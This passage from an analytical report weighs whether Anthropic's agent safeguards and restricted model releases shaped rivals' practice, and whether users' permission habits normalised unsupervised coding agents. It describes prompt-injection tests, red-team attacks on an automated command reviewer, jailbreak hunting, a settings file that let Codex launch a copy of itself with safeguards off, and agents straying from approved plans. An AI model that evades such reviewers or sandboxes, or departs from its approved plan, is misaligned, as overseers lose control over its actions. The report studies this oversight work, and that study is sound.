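| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

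These testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through (the right-hand "allowed" column). Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have blocked 943 commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's performance stayed the same.

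With more than a thousand testers and a gap this wide, chance can't explain the result. But the testers may not represent developers at work well. They had no data of their own to lose, and they didn't know the code well enough to notice when a command was out of place. Some may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. These conditions would make them less careful than a developer working on a company's live systems. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and people usually take more care when they are evaluated.

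The choice of commands probably favoured the reviewer, because they were "clearly dangerous" and the testers presumably hadn't asked for anything like them. In the March tests the reviewer mostly failed on actions that the user had half requested, where the difficulty was knowing what the user had meant. A person at the keyboard has a large advantage there. The study also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers or the reviewer refused, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March suggests that excessive blocking doesn't explain the reviewer's score, but it comes from a different set of actions.

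Even allowing generously for these problems, the reviewer probably does better than most people who click through prompts. If developers were three times as vigilant on their own projects as the testers were, they would still have caught only about 41% of such commands, and they would need to be six and a half times as vigilant to match the reviewer. The study is therefore a good argument against relying on constant permission prompts.

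The study is a weaker argument for Claude Code's particular default, because it didn't test the obvious alternative, a sandbox. Developers using Codex's default settings see far fewer prompts, and the sandbox contains much of what they miss. Fewer prompts would improve attention only slightly, since even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the benefit would have to come from the sandbox. A fair comparison would have had three groups: manual approval, automated review, and a sandbox with manual approval for actions outside it. Adding automated review to the sandbox might be better still.

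Anthropic supports the study with data from real use. It had a model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work. If developers followed that advice, the manual sessions involved riskier work, which explains some of the gap independently of the reviewer.

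Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer more aggressively. Over two weeks, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, shared the successful ones with Anthropic, and then tested the improved reviewer partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improved reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

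### The commissioned comparison with Codex

In the prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, Claude with auto mode did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic built the better reviewer. The results without a reviewer suggest another explanation:

| | No reviewer | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
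| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Without auto mode, only about two of the 2,160 attacks on the three Claude models succeeded (0.09%), so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Attacks succeeded much more often against OpenAI's model, and switching it from full access to Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. Part of that drop may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. The test is therefore good evidence that Claude's models resist these attacks better, but it can't show which company has the better reviewer.

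Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, so it didn't test the protections in either company's own browser extension. It ran OpenAI's model at its highest reasoning effort but the Claude models at "high". OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results. Since Auto-review is optional in Codex, the comparison is weak evidence of what OpenAI's customers get by default.

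### Whether rivals followed

Of the three practices, Anthropic was ahead of its large rivals only in automated review, and OpenAI has adopted that feature without making it the default. Little of these changes can be credited to Anthropic's lead, judging by the four questions about influence: who acted first, how closely the details match, whether there is a record, and whether another cause would explain the change.

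OpenAI offered a sandbox with its command-line agent, Codex CLI, six months before Anthropic offered one, so it can't have got the idea from Claude Code. Anthropic may have got the idea from OpenAI, since Codex CLI was open source and Anthropic's engineers could have read exactly how its sandbox worked. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Codex, and the company already had reason enough to build a sandbox because its users were tired of permission prompts.

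Anthropic may have influenced how OpenAI later built its sandbox. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, describes a Linux version built on the operating system features Landlock and seccomp. Anthropic had used bubblewrap with a proxy for approved sites, published the code, and encouraged other companies to use it. By March 2026 OpenAI was offering a version with bubblewrap and a proxy as an alternative. The timing and details fit copying, but bubblewrap is an established Linux tool, and business customers have obvious reasons to want a list of approved sites. OpenAI doesn't credit Anthropic in its description of the option. Influence is plausible but unproven, and it would concern only how the sandbox works, since Codex already had one by default.

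The evidence is stronger for automated review. Anthropic released its version about a month before OpenAI. Both versions stop the agent after three refusals in a row and tell it not to look for a way around a refusal. Both companies also tested for a fault they called "overeager" behaviour. But the designs differ in important ways, since OpenAI built its reviewer around the sandbox and gave it the tool results that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from its own.

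OpenAI has not said that auto mode prompted its work. Trębacz and colleagues don't mention Claude Code, and they tested their reviewer on Codex sessions from March, the month Anthropic's preview came out. A month is also little time to design, test and release such a system. OpenAI had the same problem to solve, since its staff, like Anthropic's customers, were writing rules that allowed every Python command. Anthropic may have brought OpenAI's release forward by a few weeks or influenced some details, but OpenAI would probably have built an automated reviewer in 2026 anyway.

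Changing what every user gets commits a company to much more than adding an option, so the default is a better test of whether OpenAI followed. In May 2026, OpenAI still named the user as the default reviewer. In September, it recommended starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of the desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it. In November, when *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described how Codex limits commands, the sandbox was still the boundary on macOS, Linux and Windows.

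By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text the models processed. But OpenAI (2026) describes stricter conditions than many customers would have. Employees can't turn off the sandbox, and Codex needs approval to reach unexpected sites. OpenAI evidently trusts the reviewer as one layer among several, and Anthropic's remarks on containment suggest using it the same way.

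Anthropic's claim to have influenced other labs' defaults is weakest for confirmation before purchases. Google's Mariner and OpenAI's Operator both had this safeguard months before Anthropic released a browser agent, and Anthropic's computer use beta left confirmation to developers. Mariner's confirmations are also the clearest evidence about Google's defaults, and Google can't have copied them from Anthropic, which hadn't built the safeguard yet.

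Anthropic's computer use launch may still have served as a warning to OpenAI, since Zaremba's complaint about it shows that people there noticed the missing safeguards. But any company would expect complaints and refund demands if its agent spent customers' money without asking, so neither Google nor OpenAI needed Anthropic's example, good or bad.

OpenAI still involves people in some of these decisions. Even with Auto-review on, Codex asks the user for permission to control an app through computer use. As of September 2026, OpenAI also says ChatGPT may show an approval card before it acts in a connected app, with buttons to allow or refuse the action. In October 2026, by contrast, Anthropic began replacing the request to approve each action with an automated check in most of its apps.

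## Which decisions about access changed

Default settings determine what an agent may do once somebody has it. An access decision comes earlier and determines who gets a model or feature at all, when, and for what. Companies make four kinds:

- In a staged release, a company gives a product to a small group first and to more people later.
- With vetted access, it checks who customers are and what they do before it lets them use a model.
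- It can sell a model to everybody but block certain uses, such as designing a virus.
- It can refuse certain customers, whatever they want the model for.

Anthropic has done all four. Each can reduce a company's sales, so a rival that takes the same step must have a reason, but Anthropic's example is only one possible reason.

### Staged release

Anthropic released its computer use beta before OpenAI released Operator. Both releases were partial, but they had little else in common. Any developer could join Anthropic's beta, whereas OpenAI deliberately kept its first group small. Anthropic's trial of Claude for Chrome with a thousand subscribers was much more like Operator's release, but it came after Operator.

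Staged release is also older than Anthropic. In 2019 OpenAI kept its text generator GPT-2 private, citing the danger of disinformation and spam. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares that decision with Anthropic's conduct in 2026. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies probably share the practice because of their common history, not because of each other's agent launches.

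Labs sometimes limit access because they might run short of computing power, not for safety, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra, because it could not predict demand and might not have enough computing power.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

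On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and gave it to selected defenders instead of making it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

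The model was very good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. It had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair as many as possible before attackers had similar tools, and Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared large-scale AI-driven attacks within the year. According to Anthropic, the hacking skill came from a general ability to understand and change complex software, the same ability that makes a good coding agent. The company therefore couldn't sell the coding skill without the hacking skill until it had built filters to separate them.

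In the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei counted the nine-week delay among the choices that were "very costly to us commercially". His claim is credible, because Anthropic was still turning customers away when its main rival, OpenAI, released GPT-5.5. But Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve everyone in April, in which case it would have lost some of those sales anyway. UC Today's *Google Previews Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes Mythos as extremely compute-intensive, and Anthropic was still worried about capacity in June, when it launched a successor at less than half the price.

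Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

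Those tests mostly measure how well models write exploits. The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview gave them one minor flaw and four false alarms. Anthropic had good reason to worry about exploits, but less reason to think the model had transformed the search for flaws.

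### Vetted access at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had begun vetting users two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 5 February, describes a program that gives people who verify their identity more freedom to use GPT-5.3-Codex for security work. Everyone else could still buy the model, but it refused some requests and OpenAI used automated monitoring to detect suspicious ones. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale. Even earlier, in April 2025, Google offered its experimental security model Sec-Gemini only to selected organisations, according to CyberScoop.

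Anthropic's new step was to withhold an entire general-purpose model, and OpenAI did not choose to copy it. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most thoroughly vetted could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a model already on sale that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a reply to Anthropic. OpenAI could have written that sentence or brought forward the announcement within a week, but it could hardly have created the program in that time. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed the same pattern in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that it was meant to be more permissive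 than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

In June Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's arrangement. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it released one model under two names. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, without the security filters. Everyone else got Fable 5, in which classifiers pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that switches off the safeguards for all kinds of requests. They found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams could apply for access through a verification program.

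Anthropic also required every customer of these models to let it store their data for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI had warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models for customers who wanted no storage. Anthropic's rule was broader, but the company has since relaxed it. Some vetted security customers who already had zero data retention can keep it with Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data on the customer's own infrastructure.

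| Date | Developer | Restricted model or feature | Who could use it | What everyone else could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Google | Sec-Gemini | Selected organisations | Ordinary Gemini models |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | High-risk security uses of GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified security professionals | The same model with more refusals |
| 7 April 2026 | **Anthropic** | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Older Claude models |
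| 14 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | The most thoroughly vetted defenders | GPT-5.4 |
| 9 June 2026 | **Anthropic** | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Fable 5, the same model with filters |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies approved by the government | Older GPT models, until 9 July |
| 21 July 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Ordinary Gemini models |

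OpenAI was first to introduce vetting and to sell a filtered model alongside a permissive one. If either company copied that design, it was more likely Anthropic, though the idea is obvious enough that each could have come up with it independently.

Anthropic is more likely to have influenced Google. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) justifies the limited release as giving defenders a "head start", the phrase Anthropic had used for Glasswing. Google was a Glasswing partner and had seen how the arrangement worked. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Google's own scheme, the Fairwind Program, had more than 650 partners by September. Members must limit access to their internal security teams and use protections such as multi-factor authentication. But Google had restricted Sec-Gemini a year before Mythos, and it gave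 up less than Anthropic did, because Flash Cyber was a small specialised model with few uses outside security. Google would probably have restricted the model anyway, though Anthropic probably shaped how it presented and organised the restriction.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June is the closest match to the withholding of Mythos Preview, and here the cause is on record. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked for the limit, the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies got access at first. OpenAI complied, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes its objection to making such government approval the "long-term default". OpenAI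 released the model broadly two weeks later.

OpenAI was therefore not imitating Anthropic, but Anthropic may have influenced the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind an executive order of 2 June, so this work would have begun about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. If Mythos Preview alarmed the administration into acting, Anthropic contributed to the restrictions on OpenAI's launch more by revealing what its own model could do than by setting an example of restraint.

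### Blocked uses in biology

Fable 5 initially passed most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without having been trained for the task, and somebody could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus.

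Anthropic later said that the broad filter let it offer general access to the model weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a more precise one. It then rewrote the filter's rules, which cut harmless biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Forkast. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and drug design. The safeguard therefore lost Anthropic some scientific customers but helped it sell to everyone else earlier.

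Anthropic has also exempted some users from its filters after checking their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security, according to its safeguards report. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. Its reference to the safety document for ChatGPT agent suggests that the program dates from around July 2025, about two months after Anthropic put its Level 3 safeguards on Opus 4.

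In April 2026 OpenAI went further with GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. The Decoder lists three conditions for access: research with a clear public benefit, proper controls against abuse, and use only by approved people in secure environments. Anthropic announced its plan for a biology access program in June. In September OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

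Anthropic thus had strict biology safeguards slightly before OpenAI, and OpenAI had a restricted biology model slightly before Anthropic. The designs are alike, but neither company credits the other, and their safety frameworks could well explain the similarity. Both frameworks called for stronger protection once a model could help make biological weapons, and the companies' models approached that point within months of each other. Any influence probably came earlier, through the frameworks, since Anthropic had published the first one.

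### Blocked customers from China

Anthropic has never offered Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by entities in China or other unsupported regions. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for instance, could no longer buy access. Anthropic's rule went further than that of OpenAI, which had started blocking developers' traffic from China in July 2024, but by location rather than ownership. The US government had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, which gave every American lab reason to be wary, so the timing of Anthropic's rule doesn't establish that it led its rivals to treat Chinese customers as a security risk.

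The ban is hard to enforce. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through rented computers in the United States and an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Anthropic has also found large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's output. When someone is suspected of trying this with Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, a safeguard that works without knowing who the customer is.

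### How long a restriction can help

All these measures keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until another developer releases a model with the same ability. If that developer publishes the model's weights, it can't control what people do with them. When OpenAI launched its vetting program in February, it predicted that many capable security models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

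Some evidence suggests that the gap was already small. The startup AISLE, cited by Epoch AI, claims that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and much easier than writing a working exploit, where Epoch found the real improvement. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its tasks. By November, Anthropic listed OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber at 61%. Each lab's score comes from different tasks, but such a large difference suggests that at least one rival had passed Mythos Preview within about seven months.

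Seven months can still be worth having, because software can be repaired. Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders with the restricted model fix half of the remaining serious flaws every four months. After a head start of *t* months, the share still open is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/4:

| Head start | Share of flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% |
| 7 months | 30% |
| 13 months | 11% |

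The three rows use the low, middle and high values of Epoch's estimate of how far ahead of trend the model was. Even the shortest head start is long enough to remove two-fifths of the flaws, if defenders use the time and their customers install the fixes. The objection is therefore much weaker for computer security than it first appears.

It applies more strongly in biology. Nobody can patch the human body against a new virus in a few months, so a restriction there only postpones the danger unless governments use the time to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The ban on Chinese customers has the same limit, since it may slow a Chinese lab that wants to copy Claude but doesn't make that lab's next model safer.

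### Who should decide

Even when restricting access works, a private company still chooses who gets to protect themselves first. Glasswing's original partners were mostly very large organisations, including Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors. A hospital's security team or the volunteer maintainer of an obscure program could suffer from the same flaws but was not in the first group. Anthropic expanded the project from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in early June, but still chose the members itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. OpenAI wants to replace its own judgement with objective criteria and identity checks, automated as far as possible. Google published no selection criteria when it launched its restricted model, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters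 Preview* (2026).

Amodei largely accepts the objection and argues that government should have the power to decide, under rules that limit it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft, which an aviation authority can ground. He proposes mandatory outside tests of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block its release, with protections against political favouritism. On this view, a company's restrictions on its own model are a stopgap until the law gives government that power.

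Amodei's plan answers only part of the question. A regulator could forbid the general release of a model like Mythos Preview, but the developer would presumably still choose the fifty organisations that got early access. A complete answer would also need published criteria for choosing them and a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

The US government used such a power almost immediately, though not in the way Amodei had in mind. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the process was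 neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts.

This complaint was self-interested, but the evidence Anthropic later published supports it. Having the government decide did not by itself lead to a better decision. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

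The dispute produced an unusually well-documented case of labs working on a common standard. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires from an attacker, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic's role is clear because it proposed the criteria and named the partners, but the work was prompted by a government order, not an agent launch.

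In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to research findings rather than to a model. Their systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research, but the statement did not announce a pause. The two labs acted together, so neither was following the other's example. Their similar discoveries and the agency's reported request are enough to explain why they acted alike, regardless of which had the better agents.

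## Whether the launches made unsupervised agents seem normal

Critics also say Anthropic's launches got people used to agents that act with nobody watching. This effect, which doesn't show up in a list of settings or access rules, is called normalization of autonomy: a change in what users and developers consider acceptable for an agent to do unsupervised.

Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These figures measure how much people use agents, not how closely they supervise them, and would be the same if every user read every command before approving it.

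People may also have good reason to supervise an agent less. Claude resists prompt injection much better than it did in 2025, so someone who now checks its work less often may only be responding to the evidence. Critics charge that people gave agents more freedom without evidence that it was safe. If the critics are right, we would expect to see users ignoring the maker's own warnings, or supervising less as they get used to an agent that hasn't become any safer.

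### How people supervise Claude Code

Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, which published many of them while arguing for fewer permission prompts.

| Measure | Figure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 93% in March 2026, 97% in August | Most of the commands are harmless |
| Plans rejected | 39% | People reject plans over taste as well as safety |
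| Users who have bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Some exempted only one harmless command |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts off | 25% | Some run in containers, where little can go wrong |
| Command-line users who wrote a rule allowing certain shell commands | 49.5% | Some rules are narrow |

The approval rate is the best known of these figures and the hardest to interpret. Refusals fell from 7% to 3% in five months, which could mean that people paid less attention or that newer models proposed fewer objectionable actions. The 25% of sessions in which Claude starts work without asking about anything is a more informative figure, though Anthropic hasn't said how many of those sessions ran in containers.

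Users' permission rules may be the best evidence of careless trust. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of users had in effect given blanket permission. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly a percentage point a week. Some of these users probably believed they were still supervising the agent. Rules also stay in the settings file when a more capable model is released.

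Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was still the default at the time. The paper also measures turns, which run from when Claude starts working until it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

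The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that regular users were coming to trust the agent more and trying more ambitious tasks. That fits the critics' view that people relax as they get used to agents. But someone who has watched an agent do 700 jobs has some evidence of how well it works. People who disliked giving up control may also have quit before their 750th session, which would raise the later figure even if nobody changed their mind.

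Experienced users interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic presents this as reassuring and concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. The reassurance is limited because people seem to interrupt mainly to get better work, and because they can't interrupt a deletion that takes a second. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which may have prevented harm. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

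In agents that other companies build on Claude, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. However, only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It cited an estimate by the testing group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warned that the estimate can't be compared directly with the length of a turn. The estimate also doesn't cover what the model might damage in the half of attempts that fail. The word "overhang" makes supervision sound like wasted capacity, and a developer that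 describes it this way has itself become more comfortable with autonomy.

OpenAI has seen much the same behaviour with Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that users turn off its restrictions, write rules that are too broad and approve commands they don't fully understand. They found one settings file that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the safeguards off. OpenAI also had a reason to publicise the faults of manual approval, since it was introducing an automated reviewer, but the habit clearly isn't peculiar to Claude Code.

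### Normalized deviance

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who hijacked Anthropic's computer use beta in 2024, thinks the AI industry is repeating what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". As Willison (2025) summarises Rehberger's essay, an organisation that ignores a safety rule without consequences starts to build the unsafe attitude into its culture, and this can work well for a long time. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Managers had come to treat seal damage as an acceptable risk because earlier flights with damaged seals had landed safely.

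Applied to agents, the argument is that people turn off the approval prompts, nothing bad happens, and they count this as evidence of safety. It is poor evidence when accidents are rare. Suppose one unsupervised session in 1,000 causes a serious accident. Someone who runs 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of never seeing one (0.999 raised to the power 1,000). If 100,000 people each run that many, they will have about 100,000 accidents between them, but about 37,000 of those people will have had none. A clean record means even less for prompt injection, because attackers decide when to start, and users who have not yet been attacked have learned nothing about how their agent would respond.

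Such reports spread the habit. In June 2025 the developer Armin Ronacher said in a talk that he ran Claude Code with all permission prompts off and that this made him far more productive. Willison (2025) had not been "brave enough" to try it, but after watching the talk planned to do so inside a container. That autumn Willison described useful work done with the prompts off, and warned that prompt injection makes this a dangerous way to use a coding agent. Using a container makes the practice a considered risk rather than deviance, because it limits the damage if the agent misbehaves.

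Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a broader case. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors work at Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, and published the paper in the same month as Claude Code's preview. They rank systems by how much the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
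3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to give it.
4. The model decides whether to continue and which step comes next.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They argue that risks to people, especially to their safety, privacy and security, grow with each level of autonomy. At the first four levels, the developer controls which code the agent can reach and can block dangerous connections in advance. At the fifth, the agent can create openings that nobody foresaw. They also point out that people are more likely to trust a system's mistakes when it is usually right, so a long run of good results could make unsupervised agents seem normal.

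"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code has always written and run code, so its place on the paper's scale of autonomy depends on the constraints around it. A permission prompt before each command keeps a person in control, and a sandbox limits what the agent can do even when no one is watching. A user who turns off the prompts without turning on a sandbox moves the agent to the top level of the scale.

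The paper is weaker on benefits. Mitchell and colleagues drew on earlier research and companies' product descriptions, and did not measure accidents. They found "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents, which is hard to defend now that many programmers find unattended agents so useful. That usefulness does not refute their argument that risk grows with autonomy, but whether the risk is worth taking depends on the task and on how much damage the agent could do.

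### Whether approval was only a habit

Anthropic replies that its prompts had stopped providing much supervision. If people approve 97% of requests, many by reflex, replacing those people with an automated reviewer removes little real oversight. Anthropic's experiment supports this, since the testers stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. OpenAI adds that constant prompts drive people to turn everything off.

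Both points are good arguments against the old prompts. But a 3% refusal rate still means a lot of refusals, since Anthropic says developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. A developer who answered a hundred prompts would refuse three. The reply also doesn't settle the question of norms, because an automated reviewer may catch more dangerous commands than a bored person does and still lead people to think that nobody needs to watch.

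Anthropic also designed the prompts that people learned to ignore. It can fairly say that this kind of approval failed, but it can say the same of human review in general only if it had no better kind to offer. Its own figures suggest that it had one, since people who approve nearly every command reject 39% of plans. A plan comes up once, at a natural pause, and describes the work in terms of what the user wants, while a shell command comes up in the middle of other work and is often hard to read.

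Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect many other possibilities from research on automation. Several would suit a coding agent:

- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.
- It interrupts only before consequential steps, and offers alternatives instead of a bare yes or no.
- The software occasionally plants a known error, and a reviewer who misses it takes a break or hands over to somebody else.
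- The person who reviews the work isn't the one who benefits from its approval.

Anthropic has already used a planted error as a measurement in an experiment with hired testers. A company could plant errors regularly, with its employees' knowledge, to find out which reviewers had stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results for other purposes.

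Plan review has its own weakness, because an agent can depart from a plan that its user studied carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Approving a plan would protect the user much better if the software then enforced it, for instance with a sandbox that allowed access only to the folders and sites named in the plan.

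Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these methods from cognitive science and research on how people work with machines. They offer no trial showing that the methods would work for coding agents. Users may also dislike the methods, since early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that let them rely on the machine too much. A company that made its agent more demanding could lose customers to one that didn't. Even so, Anthropic compared its reviewer only with the weakest form of human review, when it could have tested human review of plans or batches in the same experiment.

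Replacing the prompts also has a delayed drawback. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less able its operator is to take over when it fails. Claude Code's auto mode returns control to the user after repeated blocks. This is likely when something unusual is happening, and the user may not have looked at the session for hours. Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop in which developers train models on users' approvals, tired users reward plans that are confident and easy to skim, and later models become harder to supervise.

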